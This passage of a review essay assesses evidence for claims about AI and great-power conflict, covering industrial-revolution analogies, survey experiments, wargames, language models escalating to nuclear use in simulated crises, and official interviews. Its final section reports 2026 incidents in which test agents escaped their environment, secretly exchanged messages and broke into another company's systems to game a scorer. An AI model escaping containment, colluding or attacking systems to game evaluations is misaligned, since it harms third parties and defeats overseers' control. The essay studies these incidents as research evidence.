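The comparison gives much weaker support to the claims that people most want to make. It gives no good reason to believe that mutual sabotage would keep the peace, since the case that Hendrycks and Khoja consider closest ended in bombing. It also does not show that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, and the nearest precedent, the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, is a reason for caution. A proponent can reply that superintelligence would be a different kind of advantage from the bomb.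 That may well be true, but the argument would then no longer rest on the nuclear case.

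## The comparison with the industrial revolutions

The industrial revolutions give scholars at least three cases to compare with AI, while the race for the atomic bomb gives them one. The British revolution of cotton, iron and steam began in the late eighteenth century. Steel, chemicals and electricity followed in the decades before the First World War, and computers in the late twentieth century. Each time, several states had access to much the same technology, and some gained far more from it than others. Economic historians have estimated output and productivity for the main countries, although the early figures are reconstructions. Researchers can therefore compare countries and explain why they fared differently, which is the kind of analysis reviewers are used to.

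According to CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank for which Stokes wrote, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that a technological lead lets some states dominate the rest. Europeans had colonised much of the Americas and begun to conquer India before factories mattered much, so industry cannot explain all of that 80 per cent. The shift in manufacturing also took more than a century, while the lead that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would have to become decisive much sooner.

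### Two explanations of who gets ahead

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied the three revolutions with AI in mind. He published the results in 2024 as an article, "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership," in *International Studies Quarterly*, and as a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which won a prize for the year's best book in IR. The article closely follows the case study plan that Nexon described, using three historical cases.

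Ding thinks that when great inventions upset the economic balance between states, the winner is the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whether or not it invented the technology. Spreading it takes what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and technical associations that train large numbers of competent engineers. The usual explanation is instead that one state dominates innovation in a leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earns monopoly profits until others catch up.

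Some invented figures show why breadth could matter more. If a new industry makes up 4 per cent of an economy and doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 4 per cent. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 10 per cent, but in sectors that make up 70 per cent of the economy, adds 7 per cent. The second gain is larger but comes later, because thousands of firms have to learn to use the technology first.

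In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) worked out where the two explanations predict different evidence.

| What to look for | Leading a new sector | Spreading a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | After a long delay |
| Source of the advantage | Inventing first and keeping a monopoly | Adopting more widely than rivals |
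| Where growth occurs | In a few industries | Across many industries |
| Helpful institutions | Those that train the best experts and fund new research | Those that train many ordinary engineers |

### Britain, America and Japan

The British case is the least useful for telling the two explanations apart, because Britain both dominated cotton and mechanised more widely than its rivals. Ding lists iron and steam as candidates under both explanations. He therefore has to rely on timing and breadth, arguing that British growth surged late and owed more to iron machinery in many trades than to profits from cotton. Britain also had an unusually large pool of skilled mechanics, some of whom learned their trade at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

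The second industrial revolution is a better test, because Germany led in chemicals while the United States overtook everyone in productivity. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through many industries, and to the training of mechanical engineers. The Americans were not especially inventive. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to Chang Che of The New Yorker, as quoted by the publisher of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

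Japan is the most useful case because the expected outcome did not occur. Its leading industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and it dominated consumer electronics. If the usual explanation were right, Japan should have taken the economic lead. Instead, it stopped catching up in the 1990s, while American firms computerised faster. This is the sort of negative case Mahoney and Goertz recommend, since the supposed cause was present and the outcome was possible.

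In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated with Ding, among other questions, whether the outcome was really possible. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objected that Japan had only about a third of America's population and could never have matched its economy. Ding put the population figure at about half, which is closer to the truth, and replied that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person had reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. Japan's smaller population explains why it did not become the largest economy, but not why its productivity stopped catching up. Kang also suggested that Japan's politicians avoided painful reforms, which could explain both, as could the collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990. Three cases are not enough to rule out all these explanations,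 although Ding considers two broader alternatives, that foreign threats drive innovation and that a country's type of capitalism does.

Ding also used statistics in one chapter of the book, where he looks beyond the great powers at whether countries with better training in software engineering computerised more. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see this as a test of how far the theory generalises. However, it covers only the link from skills to the spread of a technology. The link from that spread to international power still rests on the historical cases, because there have been too few changes of economic leadership to run a regression on them.

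A reviewer could also ask how Ding chose the industries. His thesis includes a table of scholars' conflicting lists of leading sectors, and the usual explanation might fit the evidence better with a different list. But readers can at least see his choice and dispute it.

### What follows for the United States and China

Ding thinks AI may be the next general-purpose technology and concludes that the United States is "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". China scores well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, the measures used by people who believe in leading sectors. It does worse on software engineering and on getting ordinary businesses to use new technology. In a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, Ding used the early postwar Soviet Union as one of two cases to show that the capacity to invent differs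 from the capacity to spread inventions.

Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted that anyone could use it to make predictions. He argued that people recognize general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, and that if the benefits take decades to appear, the change in power begins long before anyone notices. Ding answered that researchers can identify such technologies early by counting how many fields of invention mention them in patents. That count measures breadth, but it doesn't help predict how long a technology will take to spread. Ding was less patient with the complaint that politicians would find his advice hard to follow, and replied that following it was their job.

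The theory counts against the claim that a state close to superintelligence will provoke an attack. If wide adoption matters more than being first, a rival has many years to catch up and little reason to bomb a data centre. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI.

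Ding complains, however, that American policymakers believe in leading sectors and are preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking to China. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they might attack out of fear of an American lead that would not be decisive. Ding's cases can't show whether they would, because he set out to explain economic growth, not war. He acknowledged this limit in 2023, when he told the Senate intelligence committee that his testimony had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security.

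### Electricity, engines and information at war

He and Allan Dafoe had examined the military side in *Engines of Power* (2023), in the *European Journal of International Security*. They point out that most theories of military innovation concern fairly narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes war more broadly but later, and partly through its effect on civilian industry. It should therefore favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base.

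*Engines of Power* uses electricity as its case study. It cites an article called "Electricity in War", which *Nature* printed in the 1870s, but electricity did little to change how wars were fought until decades later. By the First World War, submarines ran on electric motors under water and warships carried radios. The indirect effects are easier to miss. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, so a country with plenty of it was better placed to build aircraft in the Second World War.

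One case can illustrate a theory but does little to test it. To find out whether the delay is typical, a researcher would need to time the military effects of steam and computers in the same way. Still, Ding and Dafoe got a prediction about AI into a peer-reviewed security journal by basing it on past events, as Vaynman and Volpe did with arms control.

Five years earlier, Michael Horowitz had made a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), arguing that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than like any particular weapon. The military value of the combustion engine depends on how well each army uses its trucks, tanks and aircraft, so nobody asks which country "has" it. Horowitz thought private companies might spread military AI quickly and leave the first country to adopt it with little advantage. But if armed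 forces found commercial AI hard to adapt, the leaders might keep their advantage for longer. The article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, such as the program that beat the best human players at Go.

The most recent of these comparisons, Erin Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, does cover AGI. It classifies AGI as an information technology, which does physical damage only when somebody connects it to a weapon or a pipeline. Dumbacher then reviews how states have controlled three such "non-kinetic" technologies. The internet has expert reports and voluntary measures, the radio spectrum has the International Telecommunication Union, and automation has nothing. She also lists six kinetic technologies, five of which are subject to treaties: aviation, spaceflight, nuclear fission, and chemical and biological compounds.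 The sixth, autonomy in weapons, has only a political declaration. She concludes that AGI is unlikely to prompt new forms of international control, because its harms are hard to see and inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles.

If the five treaties had been distributed at random among the nine technologies, the chance that none of the three non-kinetic technologies would have one is 6 in 126, or about 5 per cent. But the telecommunications union's radio regulations are themselves a binding treaty. If we count them, six of the nine technologies have treaties, and the chance that at most one of the non-kinetic technologies would have one is 19 in 84, or 23 per cent. A reviewer would want more technologies and a stated rule for classifying them. Dumbacher's advice to look at radio and the internet before nuclear weapons is still sensible, and an author could turn her table into a proper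 dataset now, before AGI exists.

### AI as a normal technology

All four works assume to some degree that AI will spread slowly and remain a tool in human hands. Horowitz limited his article to this case, while Ding and Dafoe expect a delay because earlier technologies had one. Dumbacher briefly departs from this assumption when she warns that armed forces will have to test for AI models that hide their capabilities, a problem electricity did not pose.

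The fullest defence of the assumption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They reject the view that AI is something like "a separate species". They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future, and to recommend policy. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and a reviewer should not count support for the description as support for the prediction.

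Their argument about speed depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan, in slides based on the essay, distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into a product, early use, and the slow process by which people adapt their habits and institutions. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, so a test of the model does not show whether the product is useful. The later stages are slow because companies have to reorganise. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took decades.

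Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI largely by familiar means, such as monitoring it and restricting what it can access. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, summarises them as saying that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to maintain human control.

Critics usually concede part of the argument about speed. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But she argues that "AI is normal" does not follow from "impacts arrive gradually", because the effects may be gradual only at first. She also denies both that AI is merely a new tool and that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

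There are two main reasons to expect the pace to change. First, AI may take over the work of improving AI, whereas progress in electricity always depended on the number of human engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed line for sabotage rests on this possibility. Second, AI systems can act, and might do some of the adapting themselves. Wei and Solingen asked Ding whether AI is in a class of its own because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread, but he did not address the question in his reply.

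### Adoption and research in 2026

Recent figures on adoption mostly favour Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the logarithm of the odds, the share of users divided by the share of non-users, rises in a straight line:

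ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82) ≈ 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year

At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about the start of 2030 and nine in ten by late 2035, though two survey results are a weak basis for a curve. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920, a rise of about 0.15 a year on the same scale. AI is therefore spreading perhaps two and a half times as fast, but using AI for one task changes a firm much less than switching to electricity changed a factory.

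Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in programming. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and people did not download more software as a result. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, but it could also mean that AI is less useful than advertised.

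The figures on research look different. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so a referee would ask for an outside check. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's report on the announcement added that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

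In an outside test with less favorable results, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Even if Anthropic's number is accurate, it doesn't imply an explosion in the speed of research. If the 26 per cent measures time and AI makes that part of the work instantaneous, the other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so research becomes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the share were 90 per cent, research could be up to ten times as fast. The critics' case therefore depends on whether the share keeps rising, including for the parts that Kirgis and colleagues found hardest, and six months of data from one company cannot show that it will.

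Both sides can cite accurate figures because they are measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor write about the whole economy, in which millions of firms have to change. The critics worry about a few laboratories that already have the best models, the most computers and strong reasons to use them. Slow adoption by insurance companies is little evidence that research inside those laboratories will stay slow.

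### Applying Ding's argument to superintelligence

The difference matters when somebody uses industrial history to predict what would happen after a state built a superintelligence. Ding has not made the following argument himself, but it is a natural extension of his theory:

1. One state builds superintelligence before its rivals.
2. Its companies and armed forces gain little until they adapt the technology to thousands of uses.
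3. Adapting it takes large numbers of trained engineers, whom no country can produce quickly.
4. Rivals therefore have decades to catch up, and one with better training may overtake the leader.
5. Being first is not decisive, so rivals have little reason to attack.

The historical cases support the second step well. Steam, electricity and computers all took a long time to raise productivity, and there is no obvious reason to think a hospital or shipyard could use superintelligence properly as soon as it was finished.

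The past cases stop supporting the argument at the third step. In all three revolutions, the scarce resource was people who could fit the technology to a particular mill, workshop or office, and countries did better partly by training more of them. A superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, would presumably outdo human engineers and could adapt the technology itself. The supply of trained people, which helped set Britain, the United States and Japan apart from their rivals, would then no longer distinguish one state from another, and Ding's cases contain nothing comparable.

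Even with superintelligence, adoption could still take years. Suppose wide adoption normally takes 30 years, with 20 spent on training people and reorganising firms and 10 on building plants and power lines. If superintelligence made the training and reorganising ten times as fast but could not speed up the building, adoption would take 12 years. If it also halved the building time, adoption would take seven. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a rival might still have years to respond, though not the decades that the fourth step requires.

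A further problem with the last step is that a state might not need wide adoption to gain a military advantage. If one superintelligence in one data centre could break into an enemy's command systems, the productivity of the rest of the economy would hardly matter. Fearon's doubts about such an attack are therefore more relevant here than the history of machine tools.

An author who wanted to keep Ding's theory could test the third step now. If AI still needs skilled people to adapt it, firms and countries with more software engineers should keep adopting it faster, as Ding found with computers. If AI is beginning to supply those skills itself, their advantage should shrink as the models improve. Researchers already have data on both adoption and training. Such an article would not address superintelligence directly, but it would show whether the most important assumption is becoming more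 or less plausible.

### Why no industrial revolution is a case of loss of control

The industrial revolutions produced no machine that acted against its owner's intentions and could not be stopped. Looms maimed children and factories poisoned rivers, but when a machine caused harm, either it had broken or its owner accepted the harm.

Many writers on AI worry that competition will push governments and companies to continue when they would rather slow down, and industrialisation provides good historical cases of this. English weavers broke machines in the 1810s and the government sent soldiers against them, and no great power could risk staying agricultural while its rivals built factories. Governments have known for decades that burning coal and oil is warming the planet and have found it very hard to stop. Some people would say that humanity lost control of industrialisation itself. The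 rivalry between the machines' owners was out of control, but the machines did what people built them to do.

Under Mahoney and Goertz's principle, the industrial revolutions therefore do not count as negative cases of loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor can use the history of electricity to argue that AI will spread slowly, but they need a separate argument that people will keep control of it. Evidence on whether people will keep control has to come from systems that can act outside their instructions, as some AI agents already have.

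## Survey experiments, wargames and interviews

Industrial history, like nuclear history, can show only how people responded to older technologies, so some researchers invent a crisis and record what people do in it. A regression on preventive attacks was impossible because neither the cause nor the outcome varied, but a researcher who writes the scenario can vary the cause.

### Randomly assigned scenarios

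In a survey experiment, such as Tomz and Weeks's on strikes against a nuclear programme, a computer randomly assigns each person one version of a scenario to read. This spreads hawks and doves, and experts and novices, roughly evenly among the versions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

If researchers code one version as 1 and the other as 0, the regression slope that earlier came out as zero divided by zero is now the difference between the two groups' average answers. If 30 per cent of officials favour a strike after reading that a rival's lead in AI would be permanent, and 20 per cent do after reading that it would last a year, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size, a researcher needs about 290 people per version. It is easy to recruit that many members of the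 public, but hard to recruit that many generals.

*Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022, *International Studies Quarterly*) reports two experiments on American national security experts. One varied whether AI or human analysts had assessed the intelligence in a crisis, and the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had assessed it. In the other, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

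The two results have opposing implications for the preventive-attack claim. Officials might hesitate to act on a warning from their own AI system that a rival was close to superintelligence, but they might be readier to strike if the rival's AI had already killed someone by mistake. The experts could answer fairly realistically, because armed forces already use AI to sift intelligence and guide weapons. The findings are also relevant to existing theories of how states behave, which often depend on how leaders perceive or misperceive a rival, as the Cato Institute explained when it hosted a talk by Lin-Greenberg on this research.

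The largest of these experiments concerns a much more modest decision, whether a pictured aircraft belongs to one's own country's military or an adversary's. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in the same journal in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and the person could change the answer. The experiment randomized whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

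People changed 23 per cent of their answers. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser disagreed with people about half the time. Assuming that hardly anyone dropped an answer the adviser had supported, people switched in nearly half of those disagreements. Describing the adviser as fully tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was described as fully tested, but they followed the AI more often when it was described as still in training.

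Familiarity with AI made more difference. The probability of switching after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They had registered a prediction of this pattern before the survey.

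They describe the peak as automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. But participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a machine that is still in training, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

A reviewer would probably ask why the public's judgments about enemy aircraft matter. Horowitz and Kahn answer that fairly junior personnel make these judgments in practice, and that there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* addresses the question directly by comparing the public with people at the United States Military Academy. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that elites have not had decades of experience with AI that would make them think about it differently.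 That argument applies even better to superintelligence, because presidents have no more experience with it than the public does. But a president knows much more than the public about war, allies and faulty intelligence, and would draw on that knowledge before attacking a nuclear power.

### Games with human players

Survey respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, and their answers have no consequences for them, whereas players in a wargame argue, decide together and have to deal with the results. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution that she and two colleagues had identified four ingredients of a wargame: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

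In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Schneider recommend games for studying rare events and topics on which evidence is hard to observe. They emphasise ecological validity, meaning how closely a study's setting resembles the one in which people make the decisions being studied. Governments decide on war in groups, in a hurry and with incomplete information, and a game can reproduce those conditions much better than a questionnaire. Scholars can use games to develop or test theories, and can run their own or study the records of old ones.

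The article also discusses recruitment, bias, validity and generalisability, and a reviewer can ask about each. Have the players held jobs like the ones they are acting out? Did the designer write a scenario that favoured one outcome? Did the treatment produce the result, or did one forceful player persuade the others? Would a second group have done the same?

A game that one group plays once cannot answer the last two questions, however realistic it is, and many designers have not wanted to answer them. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) complain that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science. They propose experimental wargaming, in which researchers run the same game many times and change one thing.

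In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), published in *International Organization*, the same three scholars reported the results of such a game with 580 players. The players acted as the leaders of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Schneider and her co-authors used four versions of the game, varying whether the players' state had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command network and whether its own network was open to attack.

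The players showed no urge to fire their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them, which many strategists had feared leaders would do if they doubted their own command network. Players with a vulnerable network were more inclined to let commanders launch without further orders, or to automate the decision, which raises the risk of an accident. The researchers thought players who could hack the rival were the greater danger, because these players trusted the hack too much and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

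Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the preventive-attack claim, but its results support only part of that claim. Fear of a hidden technical weakness did not make players strike first, while confidence in a technical advantage made them more aggressive. Burdette and Demelash reached a similar view of AGI by reasoning alone. They judged that a state defending a monopoly would be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one.

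The effective sample size depends on the number of groups, because players in a group influence each other and make the decision together. If each group had five players, 580 players would make 116 groups, 58 with the hack and 58 without. Suppose 20 per cent of the groups without the hack chose some aggressive option. The researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the hack's effect only if it raised that share to about 44 per cent. They could easily miss a smaller effect, so finding no urge to strike first is weaker evidence than it would be with 580 independent decisions.

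Writing a game about superintelligence is much harder. An umpire who announces that hackers have cut a command network can explain what no longer works. If a team builds a superintelligence, the umpire has to decide what it can do, which is what James Fearon and Hendrycks and his colleagues disagree about. If the umpire rules that it can disable every enemy missile within a week, players will fight to prevent that, but the game will not have shown that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because the umpire assumed it. Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies, has the same problem. Its facilitators reported that races between the teams were common, but the designers had decided beforehand which technologies the teams could develop and what each one did.

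Defenders of wargames can reply that nobody who plays a nuclear game has fought a nuclear war either. This is partly fair, but every player knows roughly what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so two players who disagree about whether to use one are at least imagining the same thing. A better answer is for designers to vary the doubtful assumption. They could tell some groups that the superintelligence is decisive, others that it only speeds up research, and others that their advisers disagree. The designer would still have written every version, but readers could see how much the outcome depended on that assumption.

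### Language models as players

Officials are busy and games take hours, so some researchers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. Schneider and her colleagues define wargames as having human players, so a contest without them doesn't qualify, but it can produce many decisions very cheaply.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a short history of these studies. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a scenario involving a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario.

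Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, making 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move, and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

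At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the program's random accidents turned into all-out war. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, and no model used any of them.

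People have behaved differently in wargames. Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War games and found that the American officials and officers who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne says that simulations with models are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, and these three models would not match human reasoning about whether to use a nuclear weapon.

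Some of the results follow from the game's rules. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead ended the game; otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. A compromise that left both states safe earned nothing, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede, and its refusal may show only that it responded correctly to the rules.

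The finding that bears most directly on preventive attack has a similar weakness, because the scenario suggested the expected answer, which would invalidate a survey result. Payne reports that in every game in which one state was rising and the other declining, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the scenario had told them that "this opportunity may not come again". In a game against a copy of itself, Claude cited those words on the first turn as its reason to press its advantage, and on the seventh it called them an instruction.

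Payne responds to the charge that he primed the models. The two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and he argues that a familiar setting lets a model use what it has learned about strategy. He also points out that all three models played both leaders and behaved very differently in the same setting. Claude escalated steadily but always stopped short of total war, while GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. These differences are good evidence that the roles did not dictate everything. But the models all played under the same rules, which may explain the behavior they shared, such as never conceding.

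In Payne's most striking comparison, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, six wins in 12 games would be split at least this unevenly about 6 per cent of the time. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. He also reports that 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, but his table implies 90 per cent.

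A researcher could easily fix all of this by awarding points for compromise, deleting the sentence about the last opportunity, adding deadlines at random and playing a thousand games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) already extends the scenarios beyond escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Leo Keay suggests that AI could help people question their assumptions about how crises unfold. Running the same game under different rules would do that by showing which results depend on which assumption.

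Running more games would not give the models more information about superintelligence. They have no record of a real one to draw on either, but they were probably trained on a great deal of writing on the subject. If researchers asked a model how China would respond to an American superintelligence, it might well repeat what *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics predicted, so a thousand such answers would not be a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Payne himself raises the related possibility that the models treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because so many Cold War strategists did.

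Studies like Payne's are most convincing when they treat the models as the subject rather than as stand-ins for people. If governments ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, it matters that one system is cautious until it faces a deadline, whether or not a human leader would behave that way.

### Asking officials

An interviewer can ask people who have held power what they think and why. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four OpenAI authors, draws on interviews with senior figures in American national security. It quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, among others.

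None of the interviewees felt able to predict how AI would change international security. Shanahan described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will "end the human race" and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Danzig thought the effect on the armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed the technology, since they can't benefit from capabilities they are unable to use. Jeffrey Ding came to much the same conclusion from the history of electricity and machine tools.

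OpenAI has an interest in the subject because its business depends on how governments treat AI. Pruet and colleagues conclude that governments need better information from AI laboratories, and report that several interviewees wanted closer collaboration with technology companies. Both would give firms like OpenAI more influence. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and the admission that nobody knows what is coming does little to promote the company. But a reviewer would want to know how the company chose the interviewees, what it asked them and what it left out.

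Pruet and colleagues analyze preventive attack by reasoning from a simple scenario rather than from testimony. One state leads in AI and another is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually, the state that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, that state has a stronger reason to attack first. The distinction is useful, but it comes from the same sort of reasoning as the formal models. The interviews add evidence that the people who would advise a president do not know which of these two cases they face. A government that is unsure might attack for fear of missing its chance, or wait because it has no clear reason to act.

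*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology project that asks a wider group of policymakers, military planners and technical experts about the timing of advanced AI and the probability of losing control of it. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence, supported the work, so this sponsor's interests are nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. Officials' estimates of the probability of losing control can show what officials believe, but they are poor evidence of the probability itself because officials have no past cases to go on either.

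Interviews are more reliable about decisions officials have already made than about what they would do on the eve of superintelligence, because researchers can check accounts of past decisions against records. In 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A researcher could ask the officials responsible whether they feared a decisive Chinese lead, a stronger Chinese army or ordinary commercial competition, and compare their answers with memos and budgets from the time.

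### What these methods give a reviewer

Whoever writes a scenario essay decides how China reacts to an American lead, so the outcome cannot surprise the writer. In an experiment or a well-run game, other people make the decisions, so Horowitz and Kahn might have found no curve. Schneider and her co-authors tested three rival hypotheses about technology and escalation, and the players' decisions gave little support to the one about striking first out of fear. Readers can also inspect the questionnaire or the rules, object to a particular sentence and repeat the study without it. These features satisfy a reviewer who asks what would have counted against the claim, even though the crisis is imaginary.

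There are still very few such studies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the evidence on how AI will affect the risk of nuclear escalation as "only nascent" at best. No experiment on people can show whether a state will come close to superintelligence or whether its lead would be decisive, which are the first two links in the preventive-attack claim. These methods can provide evidence on the other two, whether rivals would believe a warning and how they would respond if they did.

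A researcher could study those two links now without describing a superintelligence in any detail. Officials would read that a rival is close to a breakthrough in AI, followed by three sentences that vary at random. These would state how confident the intelligence agencies are, whether they expect the lead to be permanent, and whether the rival has nuclear weapons. Although this makes eight versions, about 590 officials would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of any one sentence, because each sentence divides the whole sample in half. A fourth sentence could say that the rival has automated its nuclear retaliation. According to Payne, earlier experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) have since presented this argument to a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

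If 30 per cent of the officials favoured a strike, that would not make the probability of an attack 30 per cent. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme for years without doing so, and officials face no consequences for supporting a strike in a survey. Survey researchers usually trust the differences between versions of the survey more than the overall level of support. If a rival's nuclear weapons halved support for a strike in the survey, they would probably discourage a real government too, though nobody could say by how much.

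## Recorded incidents with AI agents as cases of loss of control

AI agents broke into strangers' computers several times in 2026, so researchers do not need to invent scenarios in which this happens. They can collect, code and compare the incidents as they do wars. An incident counts as loss of control only if the people responsible did not intend what the agents did and could not readily correct or stop them.

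### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI was testing the agents on difficult hacking exercises without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and many agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

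METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. They wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and refused to take part.

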